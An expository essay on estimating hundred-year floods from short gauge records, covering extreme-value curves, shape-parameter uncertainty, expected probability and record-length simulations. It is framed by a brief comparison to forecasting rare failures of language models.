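# Hundred-Year Flood Estimation from Short Records as a Precedent for Forecasting Rare AI Failures

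## What a hundred-year flood is and how it is estimated

Flood frequency analysis estimates how often a river will reach a given flow. Engineers use the results to set the height of levees and the size of bridge openings, and insurers use them to price flood cover. These decisions usually depend on a flood larger than any that has been measured. *Flood Estimation Handbook* (Reed, 1999) explains that flooding is so poorly tolerated in British riverside towns that designers often plan for a flood expected once in 50 or 100 years, but few gauges have run long enough to show directly how often such floods come. *Flood Frequency Analysis in the United States* (Stedinger and Griffis, 2008) reports that American records usually cover less than 100 years and often less than 30. Hydrologists therefore have to estimate the frequency of large floods from smaller ones, using an assumption about how the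 two are related.

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now face the same kind of problem that hydrologists have worked on for about a century. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a paper by the AI company Anthropic on its own research, says that developers may test a model on thousands of prompts before release, and that the model may then process billions of queries a day. A trick for getting harmful answers out of a model can fail in every one of several thousand tests and still work once in a million tries.

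### What the name means

The T-year flood is the peak flow that a river has a 1/T probability of exceeding in any year. T is the return period, the average number of years between exceedances. The hundred-year flood therefore has a 1% chance of being exceeded every year, including the year after such a flood.

People often wrongly take the name "hundred-year flood" to mean that such floods come 100 years apart. The Hydrologic Frequency Analysis Work Group's *Bulletin 17-B Guidelines for Determining Flood Frequency Frequently Asked Questions* (2002), from a US federal committee, includes a question from a homeowner repairing a house after a 100-year flood. A friend doing the work had said that improvements were safe because the next such flood was 99 years away. The committee replied that the chance of one next year was still 1 in 100.

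The probability of at least one exceedance of the T-year flood rises with the number of years N, and equals 1 − (1 − 1/T)^N. *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), the current US federal procedure, gives this probability as 26% for the hundred-year flood over a 30-year mortgage. It is about 40% over 50 years and 63% over a century. This also makes estimation harder, because a 50-year record has a 60% chance (0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times) of containing no hundred-year flood. If the record does contain one, the analyst sees only the largest of fifty numbers, with nothing to identify it as a hundred-year flood.

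A river can have a hundred-year flood twice within a decade even if the estimate was correct. The chance is about 0.4% for a river picked in advance, but among a thousand independent rivers, about four will have such a decade at any given time, and those are the rivers whose residents will question the estimate. The estimate may also be too low or too high, because nobody knows the true hundred-year flood. For non-specialists, the Environment Agency's *Flood Estimation Guidelines* (2025), the official manual for England, use the annual chance instead of return periods.

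Hydrologists usually start with the annual maximum series, which lists the largest flow in each year of a gauge record. If a year has two big floods, the series includes only the larger one. Hydrologists can instead use every peak above some threshold. Benson (1962), in *Evolution of Methods for Evaluating the Occurrence of Floods*, a review for the US Geological Survey (USGS), objected that the extra peaks mostly improve the lower part of the curve, where data are already plentiful, and that the analyst must then decide when two neighbouring peaks count as one flood. The choice hardly matters for rare floods. A ten-year flood in the annual series is a 9.5-year flood in the threshold series, and the Environment Agency treats the two scales as equivalent from about 20 years upward.

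### One estimate from start to finish

This example uses an invented river with twenty years of records. Its annual peak flows, in cubic metres per second and in order of year, are 183, 240, 137, 208, 161, 284, 150, 197, 115, 221, 174, 346, 202, 129, 249, 186, 154, 271, 169 and 224. The task is to estimate the river's hundred-year flood.

The analyst sorts the peaks from largest to smallest and gives each one a plotting position, which is its return period on the graph. The common rule is (n + 1)/m for the m-th largest of n values. With twenty years of data, the largest flood has a plotting position of 21 years and the second largest 10.5 years. The last column of the table gives the flow at the same return period on the curve fitted below.

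| Rank | Peak flow | Plotting position (years) | Annual chance | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 346 | 21 | 4.8% | 310 |
| 2 | 284 | 10.5 | 9.5% | 278 |
| 3 | 271 | 7 | 14.3% | 258 |
| 4 | 249 | 5.25 | 19.0% | 244 |
| 5 | 240 | 4.2 | 23.8% | 233 |
| 10 | 197 | 2.1 | 47.6% | 194 |
| 20 | 115 | 1.05 | 95.2% | 124 |

The rule is justified because, over many records of n years, m/(n + 1) is the average of the true annual probabilities of exceeding the m-th largest flood. Other rules have their own justifications, and they disagree about the largest floods, where the differences matter most. The oldest and simplest, n/m, gives the largest flood in this record a return period of 20 years. A rule based on the median instead of the average gives about 29 years, and the American engineer Allen Hazen's rule, 2n/(2m − 1), gives 40. Benson disliked Hazen's rule because it artificially lengthens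 the record. England and colleagues use plotting positions mainly as a visual check on a curve that they fit by other means, so the choice of rule matters less in their method.

The next step is the curve. A simple and popular one is the Gumbel distribution, after the statistician Emil Gumbel:

F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ))

F(x) is the probability that the year's largest flow stays below x. The location μ sets where most of the floods lie, and the scale σ sets how widely they spread. One way to estimate them is to match the distribution's mean and standard deviation to those of the record, which are 200 and 57.6. For a Gumbel distribution, the scale is 0.78 times the standard deviation, about 45, and the location is the mean minus 0.577 times the scale, about 174.

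What remains is to read off the 1% level, the flow at which F(x) equals 0.99. For any return period the formula is

x_T = μ − σ ln(−ln(1 − 1/T))

For T = 100, the logarithmic term is −4.60, so the hundred-year flood is 174 + 45 × 4.60 = 381 cubic metres per second.

No flood in the record reached 381. The largest measured 346, and the fitted curve gives it a return period of about 46 years, more than double the return period implied by its plotting position. Refitting the curve without that year lowers the estimate of the hundred-year flood to 341. Benson remarked that people who fit curves to floods had rediscovered this effect many times.

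The extrapolation ratio, which is the target return period divided by the years of record, measures how far an estimate goes beyond its data. For a 100-year flood estimated from 20 years of record, the ratio is 5. For a language model, the corresponding ratio is the number of queries in deployment divided by the number in the evaluation, so a thousand test prompts and a billion deployment queries give a ratio of one million. Benson complained of published reports that gave 100-year, 1,000-year and even 10,000-year floods from less than 50 years of record, which means ratios above 2 for the 100-year floods and above 200 for the 10,000-year floods. Errors grow as the target moves further from the data, and much of that growth depends on how the upper end of the curve bends.

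### Why yearly maxima might follow a known curve

The case for Gumbel's curve rests on a theorem about maxima, analogous to the central limit theorem for averages. Suppose daily flows are independent and share one distribution F. The largest of n flows is below x only if all n are, which has probability F(x)^n. If large flows become exponentially rarer with size, so that a single day's flow exceeds x with probability e^(−x), then the largest of n flows is below ln n + y with probability (1 − e^(−y)/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches exp(−e^(−y)), the Gumbel distribution.

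The useful part is how much has dropped out. The behaviour of ordinary days makes no difference to the limit, because only the rate at which the tail thins out counts. Tails that thin more slowly than an exponential, as a power of x, lead to a heavier limit. Tails that stop at some maximum can lead to a limit that also stops. A single formula, the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, covers all these cases:

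F(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The new number ξ is the shape parameter. When it is positive the upper tail is heavy, and very large floods are much less rare than a Gumbel curve would make them. At zero the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution. When it is negative the river has a finite upper limit, at μ − σ/ξ. (Some hydrologists write the parameter with the opposite sign.) The T-year flood is now

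x_T = μ + (σ/ξ)([−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1)

If the invented river's location stays at 174 and its scale at 45, shapes of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 give ten-year floods of 265, 275 and 288 cubic metres per second, which are hard to tell apart with twenty scattered points. The hundred-year floods are 340, 381 and 437. With a shape of 0, which is the Gumbel distribution, each tenfold increase in return period adds about 104 cubic metres per second, so the levels rise in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the return period. With a shape of 0.1, each tenfold step is about a quarter larger than the one before. With −0.1, the steps shrink and the curve flattens towards a ceiling of 624.

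Real rivers meet the theorem's conditions only loosely, as Benson pointed out. Each day's flow depends on the previous day's, and 365 days is not a large number in the sense the theorem requires. Gumbel's argument concerned daily flows, while engineers apply it to momentary peaks. Benson's remaining objection, that some yearly maxima come from ordinary rain, some from snowmelt and some from hurricanes, looks the most damaging for rare floods. Hydrologists call this a mixed population. The theorem assumes draws from one distribution, so it offers little help with hurricane floods if the record doesn't yet contain any. The method also needs stationarity, the assumption that the distribution does not change over time.

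Long flood records also did not fit any single curve. The USGS plotted about 100 of the longest records in the United States on several kinds of graph paper, each ruled so that one theoretical distribution would appear as a straight line. The records did not plot as straight lines across the whole country on any of these papers. The points tended to curve upward in some regions and downward in others, so chance alone could not explain the misfit. Benson concluded that all the methods then in use amounted to empirical curve fitting, including Gumbel's, since Gumbel's later work left the analyst to choose among three limiting forms according to the data. That seems largely right, though the theorem does give a reason to look first at the GEV family. It does not supply the shape parameter, which is most of what anyone needs to know to extrapolate.

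### From flood formulas to official procedures

Engineers were estimating the size of floods long before they estimated how often floods would occur. The typical early formula was Q = C·A^n, where Q is the flood, A the drainage area, C a regional coefficient and n a constant between 0.5 and 1. To fit it, an engineer plotted a region's peak flows against drainage area on logarithmic paper and drew a line through the middle of the points or over the top of them. Depending on the line, the formula gave a high average or the worst flood in local experience. Talbot's widely used version gave the cross-section of a railway or road culvert directly, assuming that water could pass through at ten feet per second, but it did not show how often the culvert would overflow.

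Benson dates statistical methods to about 1914. In that year the American engineer Weston Fuller published a formula in which a flood exceeds the average annual flood by an amount proportional to the logarithm of its return period. Hazen introduced graph paper the same year on which a normal distribution plots as a straight line. Fuller's formula has nearly the form that Gumbel's theory would later justify. Its weakness was that the coefficient setting the slope varied from 0.7 to 4.5 between localities, and engineers still had to find it from records.

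By the middle of the century, analysts had many distributions to choose from but disagreed about whether to fit one at all. Supporters of fitting argued that two analysts with the same record would get the same answer. Benson replied that this is no merit if the answers are "uniformly unsound", and that a person looking at a graph can discount one freak flood where a formula cannot. He quoted an engineer named Thomas, who wrote in 1948 that elaborate fitting was no more reliable than extending the curve by eye beyond the range of the recorded floods. For the studies that followed his review, Benson had the curves drawn by hand.

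US agencies adopted a standard flood distribution more out of administrative need than for statistical reasons. Stedinger and Griffis recount that in the mid-1960s the United States was preparing a national flood insurance programme, and its agencies needed a common method. Bulletin 15, issued in December 1967, gave them the log-Pearson Type III distribution. Benson published a paper on uniform federal methods the next year. Bulletins 17, 17A and 17B revised the guidance between 1976 and 1982, and Bulletin 17C, by England and colleagues, followed more than thirty years later.

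In its simplest form, the federal method takes the logarithm of each annual peak, computes the mean, standard deviation and skewness of the logarithms, and uses these to fit a three-parameter curve. Skewness measures lopsidedness and affects the curve much as the shape parameter affects the GEV. A short record gives a poor estimate of skewness, so analysts average that estimate with a value from the surrounding region. Without this averaging, the invented record gives a hundred-year flood of 381, the same as the Gumbel fit. The agreement is not evidence that either estimate is right, because both come from the same twenty numbers.

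Stedinger and Griffis defend the official choice on related grounds. They see little to gain from replacing the standard, because reasonable distributions usually differ from one another by much less than the uncertainty in any one estimate, and the true distribution will never be known. This is a fair argument for having a standard, but a weaker one for trusting it far beyond the data, where the differences between curves widen. England and colleagues ask for at least 10 years of record, and for floods rarer than the 200-year level they generally want evidence from outside the gauge record as well.

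British analysts estimate the hundred-year flood differently. The Flood Studies Report set out national methods in 1975, and the Flood Estimation Handbook largely replaced it in 1999. An analyst following the handbook estimates the median annual flood at the site and multiplies it by a growth factor, the ratio of the T-year flood to that median. The growth factor usually comes from the combined records of similar rivers. On the invented river the median is about 192, so a hundred-year flood of 381 corresponds to a growth factor of 2.0. *The FEH 2025 statistical method update* (Vesuviano and Griffin, 2025) recalibrated the equations with typically 19 more years of data per gauge, without changing the structure. The Environment Agency added the update to its guidelines in September 2025, along with a warning that even many weeks of work will not produce a definitive figure for the 1% flood.

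Both national procedures start by assuming stationarity. A January 2026 bulletin from the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE, 2026) now requires project teams to examine that assumption by assessing changing conditions for nearly all civil works that rely on flood frequencies. Water management decisions that look less than ten years ahead are exempt. The basic assessment can justify a more cautious design, but it cannot be used to change the flood estimate. To do that, a project team needs approval for a second, in-depth study.

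## Why uncertainty grows with distance from the data

An estimate of the hundred-year flood can go wrong in three ways. The first is sampling error, where the gauge happens to record an unusually wet or dry run of years and the fit is off even though the analyst chose the right kind of curve. The analyst may also have the right family of curves but the wrong shape parameter. Or the river's largest floods may follow no curve in the family, perhaps because their cause has not yet appeared in the record. A quoted margin of error usually reflects sampling error, which has the best-developed theory but is likely to be the smallest of the three errors far beyond the record.

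### Sampling error when the curve is right

Take a river whose annual peaks really do follow a Gumbel distribution. Its T-year flood is x_T = μ + σy, a straight line in the quantity

y = −ln(−ln(1 − 1/T))

which hydrologists call the Gumbel reduced variate. It equals 4.60 for the hundred-year flood, and for long return periods it is almost the same as ln T. An analyst who estimates the location μ and the scale σ from n years of data makes some error in each, and the formula multiplies the error in σ by y.

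Tiago de Oliveira (2017), in *Statistical Analysis of the Gumbel Model*, gives the size of these errors for maximum likelihood, a method that picks the parameters under which the observed record would have been most probable. Combining them gives the variance of the estimated flood when n is large:

variance of x_T = (σ²/n)(1.109 + 0.514y + 0.608y²)

The 1.109 comes from error in the estimated location and the 0.608y² from error in the estimated scale. The middle term is there because these two errors tend to go in the same direction.

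Suppose the location is 100, the scale is 30 and the record covers 50 years. The hundred-year flood is 100 + 30 × 4.60 = 238. The bracket is 1.109 + 2.36 + 12.87 = 16.34. Multiplying by 900/50 gives a variance of 294, so the standard error is about 17, and roughly two records in three would give an estimate between 221 and 255. Nearly four-fifths of that variance comes from the last term, which is error in the slope of the line. The data fix the line most precisely near the middle of the record, and a small error in slope causes a larger error in the estimate the further the line is extended.

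The uncertainty grows slowly, though. The standard error is 7% of the estimate at 100 years and 9% at 10,000 years. It never passes 11%, however long the return period, because the flood and its standard error both end up growing in proportion to y. But the formula holds only if the curve is known to be Gumbel, and the analyst doesn't know this. So nobody should believe the formula's implication that fifty years of measurements would fix the million-year flood to within about 10%.

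### What a small change of shape does

In the table below, the location is 100, the scale is 30, and only the shape parameter varies. The third column gives the standard error from the formula above for 50 years of record.

| Return period (years) | Shape 0 (Gumbel) | Standard error if Gumbel is right | Shape 0.1 | Shape 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 168 | 10 | 176 | 185 |
| 50 | 217 | 15 | 243 | 277 |
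| 100 | 238 | 17 | 275 | 326 |
| 1,000 | 307 | 25 | 399 | 547 |
| 10,000 | 376 | 32 | 554 | 896 |

At ten years all three curves lie within two standard errors of one another. At 10,000 years the curve with shape 0.1 is more than five standard errors above the Gumbel curve, and shape 0.2 gives more than twice the Gumbel flow. If engineers build a spillway for the Gumbel 10,000-year flood of 376 and the true shape is 0.1, floods will exceed that flow about once in 690 years. If the true shape is 0.2, they will exceed it about once in 190 years. The error is smaller for the Gumbel hundred-year flood of 238, whose true return period would be 45 years with shape 0.1 and 27 years with shape 0.2.

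Fifty years of data barely separate these curves, because the curves differ mostly in how often they produce floods that are rare in a record of that length. In fifty years, the Gumbel river has on average one year with a peak above 217, its fifty-year level. The river with shape 0.1 has 1.8 such years, and the river with shape 0.2 has 2.7. The analyst therefore has to distinguish the curves by whether the record contains one such year or two or three. But a Gumbel river will have two or more 26% of the time, and a river with shape 0.1 will have one or none 45% of the time. In practice the task is harder because the location and scale are also unknown, and a slightly larger scale can look like a slightly heavier tail over the range of the data.

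A formula in the standard handbook chapter *Frequency Analysis of Extreme Events*, by Stedinger, Vogel and Foufoula-Georgiou, leads to the same conclusion. If a river's floods really follow a Gumbel distribution, which has shape zero, the variance of the estimated shape is 0.5633/n for n years of data. This assumes a fit by L-moments, which are summaries of the ranked data that a single huge flood distorts less than it distorts the ordinary skewness. With 50 years of data the standard error is 0.106, larger than the difference between the Gumbel shape and a shape of 0.1. Reducing it to 0.05, so that a shape of 0.1 would be two standard errors from zero, takes 225 years. The chapter also notes that the shape typically lies between −0.2 and 0.2. With 50 years of data, two standard errors either side of zero cover that whole range, so the record on its own adds little to what a hydrologist would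 have guessed before seeing it.

### Can theory supply the shape?

The best argument for extrapolating is that the limit theorem for maxima might determine the distribution's shape when the data can't. Most of the distributions that hydrologists use for individual storms or daily flows, including the exponential, gamma, normal and lognormal, have maxima that approach the Gumbel distribution. On this view, the analyst has a reason to expect the straight line to continue besides its fit to the data.

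A second argument leads to the same GEV family. Suppose that floods above some threshold arrive at random times, and that the amounts by which they exceed the threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution. Stedinger and colleagues show that the annual maximum then follows a GEV distribution above the threshold, with the same shape parameter. This argument doesn't require a large number of floods each year, but it does require the right distribution for the excesses, so it still depends on an assumption about the tail.

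According to a statistics textbook that Benson quoted, an analyst who extends an equation past the data because of a logical analysis is relying on that logic, not on the statistical fit, to justify the result. Some of Benson's own objections to Gumbel's argument deserve more weight than others.

Dependence between days now seems to be the smallest of the problems. Koutsoyiannis (2004), in *Statistics of extremes and estimation of extreme rainfall*, cites a 1974 proof by the statistician Leadbetter that the same limits hold for dependent values, as long as extremes far apart in time do not influence each other. The limits can therefore hold even if a wet Monday makes a wet Tuesday more likely.

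The small number of events is much more serious. Koutsoyiannis reckons that a site has somewhere between ten and a hundred storms or floods a year. One of his examples shows why this isn't enough. Let a single event exceed size x with probability e^(−√x). This tail thins out fast enough for the theorem to promise a Gumbel limit. With n events a year, the T-year level is very nearly

x_T = (ln n + y)² = (ln n)² + 2y ln n + y²

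A Gumbel curve would stop at the term in y. The y² term bends the real curve upwards, and it becomes negligible only when 2 ln n is much larger than y. For the hundred-year level with 50 events a year, the term in y is 36 and the y² term is 21. With a million events a year they are 127 and 21, so the curve still bends. A straight line through this river's two-year and ten-year levels would be 14% too low at 100 years and 36% too low at 10,000. The theorem is correct, and the maxima do converge towards a Gumbel distribution, but no river has enough floods in a year to reach it. Stedinger and colleagues, who generally favour curve fitting, also say that convergence is often too slow for this argument alone to justify an extreme-value distribution.

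Other distributions are no better justified. The engineer Ven Te Chow defended the lognormal distribution using the central limit theorem. He argued that if many independent factors multiply together to make a flood, their logarithms add, and sums tend towards the normal distribution. Benson replied that in his own work on flood peaks, only two or three factors had most of the effect, and they were not entirely independent. He also quoted the statisticians Dixon and Massey, who warned that a transformation that makes data normal near the average may fail in the tails. Checking the tails might take thousands of observations, they said, and a flood record supplies only one a year.

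### Gumbel or something heavier

Benson's point about several causes turned out to have a definite consequence for the tail. Koutsoyiannis supposes that storms vary in character from season to season or from one run of years to the next. Within any one spell the tail is thin, and an event exceeds x with probability e^(−αx), but α changes between spells. If α itself follows a gamma distribution, with parameters τ and β, the overall probability of exceeding x is

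(1 + x/β)^(−τ)

This is a power law, and its maxima have a positive shape parameter, 1/τ. The mixture has a heavy tail even though each of its components has a thin one, because the spells with small α produce nearly all of the largest events.

Koutsoyiannis found much the same with only two states. The simulated climate was in a wet state a quarter of the time and a dry one otherwise, and each state on its own had a thin tail. A GEV curve with shape 0.20 fitted 4,000 simulated maxima well, while a Gumbel curve was far too low for the largest of them. When he replaced the two states with a single average one, the Gumbel curve fitted. With just two states, though, the very largest events all come from the wet one, so the tail must eventually become thin again. The shape of 0.20 therefore describes only the range he simulated, and extending the curve much further would overestimate the floods.

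Koutsoyiannis argues that so many records seemed to support the Gumbel distribution because they were short. If the true shape is 0.15, a standard test fails to reject Gumbel 62% of the time with 50-year records and 80% of the time with 20-year records. Engineers also commonly fitted the distribution by matching the record's mean, standard deviation and skewness, which made the problem worse. In 20-year records, this method lowers the estimated shape by about 0.15 on average, so the typical estimate for such a heavy-tailed site would be zero, the Gumbel shape. An engineer with two decades of data would therefore expect a good Gumbel fit whether or not the tail was heavy.

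The second part of *Statistics of extremes and estimation of extreme rainfall* (Koutsoyiannis, 2004) provided a fairer test by using longer records, 169 daily rainfall series from Europe and the United States that each covered 100 to 154 years. The two better-fitting methods gave a positive shape parameter at more than 90% of the stations, with an average of 0.10. Further analysis in the paper put the common value at 0.15. The individual estimates ranged from slightly below zero to above 0.3, but that spread is mostly noise. When Koutsoyiannis generated 169 artificial records that all shared one shape parameter, their skewness varied as widely as that of the real records. For Athens, the Gumbel curve gives half the rainfall of the heavy-tailed curve at a return period of 20,000 years.

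Koutsoyiannis notes that the two curves hardly differ for return periods below about 50 years. A city drain designed for a five- or ten-year storm needs no fitted curve if there are a few decades of data. But the choice of curve matters for a dam, because owners who will accept at most a 1% chance of overtopping in a century need to estimate the 10,000-year flood.

This is good evidence about rain, but floods also depend on soil, snow and the shape of the river's valley, so they need separate evidence. Koutsoyiannis cites several studies that found tails heavier than Gumbel in floods too. Merz (2022), in *Understanding Heavy Tails of Flood Peak Distributions*, reports that flood peaks often have heavy tails, but that it is very difficult to predict how heavy. These findings make the Gumbel curve look like a poor and risky default for rare floods, but they don't show that 0.15, or any other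 number, is right for a particular river.

### Klemeš's objection to tail fitting

The hydrologist Vít Klemeš thought the argument over which curve to use missed the point. In *The Improbable Probabilities of Extreme Floods and Droughts* (1997), he accepts that a fitted curve can summarize observations and fill the gaps between them, but he objects to calling it a model and then extending it beyond the data. He argues that a model has to rest on some understanding of how the floods arise, and that without this understanding the word is "just an inflated name for an interpolation formula".

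He imagines two rivers with nearly the same list of annual peaks, and so the same best-fitting curve, although snowmelt causes the floods on one and thunderstorms cause them on the other. There is no reason to expect their 10,000-year floods to be alike. A record may also lack a cause of extreme floods, and his example is eastern Canada, where most annual peaks come from snowmelt but an occasional hurricane brings a flood far larger than snowmelt could produce. The curve can't account for physical limits either. An analyst could calculate a million-year flood for the Manitou River, on an island in Lake Huron, but the conditions needed to produce it might wash away both the river and the island.

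Klemeš also criticizes the step from past frequency to future probability. A histogram of a sine wave's values looks like a probability distribution, even though the wave is not random. He argues that hydrologists do something similar when they discard the order of past floods and treat each year as an independent draw from the same distribution. The mathematics also requires a very long record, but the longer the record, the harder it is to believe that the climate and the river basin stayed the same throughout.

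Flood risk can change over decades, as it has in eastern Australia. *Estimating extreme flood events* (Franks, White and Gensen, 2015) reports that the average annual flood on a typical river in northern New South Wales was about twice as large after 1945 as before, and that the risk fell again in the mid-1970s. These shifts follow a slow oscillation in the temperature of the Pacific. Using a reconstruction of that oscillation over past centuries, Franks and colleagues estimate that with 30 years of data, there is a 10% chance that the estimate of the hundred-year flood is wrong by more than a factor of three. With 150 years of data, that factor is still more than two. The Gumbel variance formula would give much smaller errors because it assumes that every year is drawn from the same unchanging distribution.

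Defenders of curve fitting concede much of this. Stedinger and colleagues say that even if hydrologists knew the true distribution, it would probably have too many parameters to be very useful. They see the practical task as choosing a simple, reasonable curve that gives estimates accurate enough for the decision. They also say that with 10 to 100 observations, hydrologists generally estimate events no rarer than those with a 1% annual chance, though spillway designers sometimes ask for estimates of events with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance.

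Koutsoyiannis replies that the main alternative is worse. Many dam designers use the "probable maximum precipitation", originally meant as the most rain that could physically fall at a place. To calculate it, meteorologists take a large storm and scale it up to the dampest air on record, which often covers only about 50 years. A record of 100 or 200 years would contain damper air, so the supposed limit is also an extrapolation from a short record, but without a probability attached. In an earlier study, Koutsoyiannis found that values from one common version of the method had return periods of around 60,000 years. Rainfall above the supposed limit is therefore rare but possible, and a designer who believes in an absolute maximum will not plan for it.

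Klemeš wrote that engineers had been saying for at least 50 years that they could not wait for better science, and that the science could have been done in that time. He also argued that decisions based on bad numbers presented as good ones are generally worse than decisions made in the knowledge that no good estimate exists. That is plausible for a million-year flood, but he gives no evidence for it, and it is hard to see how a town would choose the height of a levee on that basis. Klemeš's *Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions. I* (2000) makes the narrower and more defensible claim that the more refined mathematics of recent decades has not made the extrapolated tails any more credible than the rougher methods of 50 years earlier did.

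The two sides differ more in tone than in substance, and much depends on the extrapolation ratio. With 50 years of record and a hundred-year target, the ratio is 2, and the three shapes in the table give floods from 238 to 326. That range is uncomfortably wide, but a designer can add a margin to cover it. At 10,000 years, the ratio is 200 and the range is 376 to 896. Klemeš seems to be right at that distance, because the answer depends almost entirely on the assumed shape and on whether the river can flood in some way that hasn't happened yet.

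### Expected probability

Even if the Gumbel curve is correct, a levee built to the best estimate of the hundred-year flood will, on average, have more than a 1% annual chance of overtopping. This happens because of how errors in the estimated flow translate into errors in probability.

For the river with location 100, scale 30 and 50 years of record, the true hundred-year flood is 238 and the standard error of the estimate is 17. The true annual chance of exceedance is 1.8% for an estimate one standard error too low, at 221, and 0.57% for one equally far too high, at 255. These chances average about 1.2% rather than 1%, because estimating too low adds more risk than estimating too high by the same amount removes.

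Averaging over all the estimates that might have come out of a 50-year record multiplies the intended chance by roughly

exp(v/2n)

where v is the bracket in the variance formula, here 16.34. The factor is 1.18, so levees designed in this way would overtop about once in 85 years on average. With 20 years of record the factor is 1.5. For a 10,000-year target with 50 years of record it is about 1.8, which turns an intended chance of 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 5,600. Hydrologists call the averaged figure the expected probability. To bring it back down to 1% with 50 years of data, the designer would use a flow of about 243 instead of 238.

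Whether to make the adjustment depends on the purpose. *Flood frequency* (Thomas, 1976) showed that the ordinary curve estimates a median, so the true flood is about as likely to be above the estimate as below it. The adjusted curve estimates the average frequency of flood years. Someone who wants a fair description of one river may reasonably prefer the median, but an insurer covering houses on a thousand rivers needs the average because it pays for the floods that actually happen.

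The adjustment above covers only sampling error, and doubt about the shape has a far larger effect. If the designer knows the location and scale exactly but thinks shapes of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 are equally likely, a levee built for 238 has an average annual chance of overtopping of about 1 in 43. For a spillway built for the Gumbel 10,000-year flood, the average annual chance is about 1 in 430, and more than three-quarters of that comes from the 0.2 shape.

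## How many years of record are needed: simulation experiments

A simulation lets a hydrologist check an estimate of the hundred-year flood against the true value, which is unknown for a real river. The hydrologist starts by choosing the true curve, here the same Gumbel curve as before, with location 100, scale 30 and a hundred-year flood of 238. To generate one year's peak, a computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and converts it to the flow 100 − 30 ln(−ln u). A draw of 0.31 gives a flow of 95, and a draw of 0.83 gives 150. Fifty draws make a fifty-year record. The hydrologist fits a curve to this record as if it came from a gauge, reads off the hundred-year flood and notes how far it is from 238. Repeating this several thousand times shows the range of errors that fifty-year records produce for that curve.

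The variance formula for the Gumbel curve gives about the same range without simulation, but it is accurate only for long records. Simulation also works for ten-year records and for methods that have no formula, such as drawing the curve by eye.

### Benson's thousand-year record

Benson ran an early experiment of this kind in 1952. It circulated little until Dalrymple (1960) printed it in *Flood-frequency analyses, Manual of Hydrology*, for the USGS. Benson began with 1,000 annual peaks that lay exactly on a straight line on Gumbel graph paper. He drew peaks from these at random to make records of 10, 25, 50 and 100 years, and plotted a frequency curve for each. He also extended the curves beyond the end of the record, following the trend of their lower parts, to test how far such extensions could be trusted.

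The curves varied a great deal, although every peak came from the same line. Benson pointed out that a real gauge with 25 years of data could, by chance alone, have produced any of his 25-year curves. Even the hundred-year records varied more than expected.

The mean annual flood is the average of the yearly peaks, and on a Gumbel curve it has a return period of only 2.33 years. Benson found that it takes 12 years of record to estimate even such a frequent flood to within 25% in 95% of cases.

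The experiment was small by later standards. If each peak is used only once, a thousand peaks make a hundred ten-year records but only ten hundred-year records, which are too few to show directly what happens in 95% of cases.

Benson warned that the numbers depended on his starting assumptions. The length of record needed to estimate the mean annual flood depends mostly on how much the river varies from year to year. The standard error of an average of n peaks is their standard deviation divided by √n, so 12 years is right for a river whose standard deviation is about 44% of its mean (1.96 × 0.44/√12 = 0.25). The invented river with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 57.6 would need only about five years, and a desert stream whose standard deviation equals its mean would need about 61.

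### Rarer floods and other curves

For rare floods, the assumptions about the curve matter much more. The table below gives the years of record needed to estimate a flood to within 25% in 95% of cases, on a river whose standard deviation is 44% of its mean. The figures come from large-sample formulas for maximum likelihood, so the smaller ones are only approximate.

| Return period (years) | Analyst knows the curve is Gumbel | Analyst estimates the shape; true shape is 0 | Analyst estimates the shape; true shape is 0.1 |
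|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 18 | 22 |
| 25 | 18 | 30 | 43 |
| 50 | 20 | 46 | 68 |
| 100 | 21 | 66 | 104 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 360 | 670 |

An analyst who knows that the curve is Gumbel needs 21 years of data for the hundred-year flood and only six more for the 10,000-year flood, which is implausibly few. If the analyst must also estimate the shape, the hundred-year flood takes 66 years of data even when the true shape is zero, and about a century when it is 0.1. Reducing the error from 25% to 10% takes about six times as many years in every case, because errors shrink only with the square root of the record length.

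The number of years needed also depends on the fitting method. Maximum likelihood makes the best use of a long record when the family of curves is right. An analyst who instead fits a Gumbel curve by matching the record's mean and standard deviation needs about 32 years of record to estimate the hundred-year flood, compared with 21 for maximum likelihood.

*Record Length Requirements for Annual Maximum Flood Series* reports a later simulation that used the log-Pearson Type III distribution, the US federal standard. The simulation was meant to give engineers graphs of the accuracy to expect for the 2-, 10- and 100-year floods. Accuracy was lower for longer return periods and more skewed distributions, and the results agreed well with a worked example in Bulletin 17B.

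In these calculations the analyst fits the same family of curves that produced the data. A harder test is to draw the records from one family and fit another. Suppose the true curve has location 100, scale 30 and shape 0.1, and the analyst fits a Gumbel curve by matching the mean and standard deviation. As the record grows longer, the estimate of the hundred-year flood settles at 261, but the true value is 275. The estimate of the 10,000-year flood settles at 422, but the true value is 554. A spillway built for 422 would overflow about once in 1,470 years, and an analyst who kept fitting Gumbel curves would not discover the mistake by collecting more data.

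On a short record, fitting the wrong family of curves can give better estimates than fitting the correct one. With 50 years of data, the Gumbel estimate of the hundred-year flood has a root mean square error of about 38, even though Gumbel is the wrong family. Fitting the correct three-parameter family by maximum likelihood gives an error of about 47, because the estimated shape varies so much from one record to the next. The correct family does better only when the record is longer than about 200 years.

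This complicates any experiment that ranks methods by their average error. With 50 years of data, the Gumbel curve has a smaller typical error than the three-parameter fit even for the 10,000-year flood, about 150 against 250. But the Gumbel estimates of that flood are nearly always too low, while those of the three-parameter fit can be too high or too low, so a dam owner would be unwise to choose between them on average error alone.

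### Where the rules on record length come from

Most of engineers' rules about how much data to require seem to come from practice, not experiments. *Data Requirements for Statistical Analysis*, the Texas transportation department's (TxDOT) guidance for highway drainage, gives minimum records of 8 years for the 10-year flood, 10 for the 25-year flood, 15 for the 50-year flood and 20 for the 100-year flood. It credits these numbers to USGS practice. One USGS report on small river basins in a single state had only eight years of data and gave no estimates for floods rarer than the 10-year flood. Carter and Benson's *Concepts for the Design of Streamflow Data Programs* puts the usual requirement for a state's principal streams at 25 years, because users need more accuracy there.

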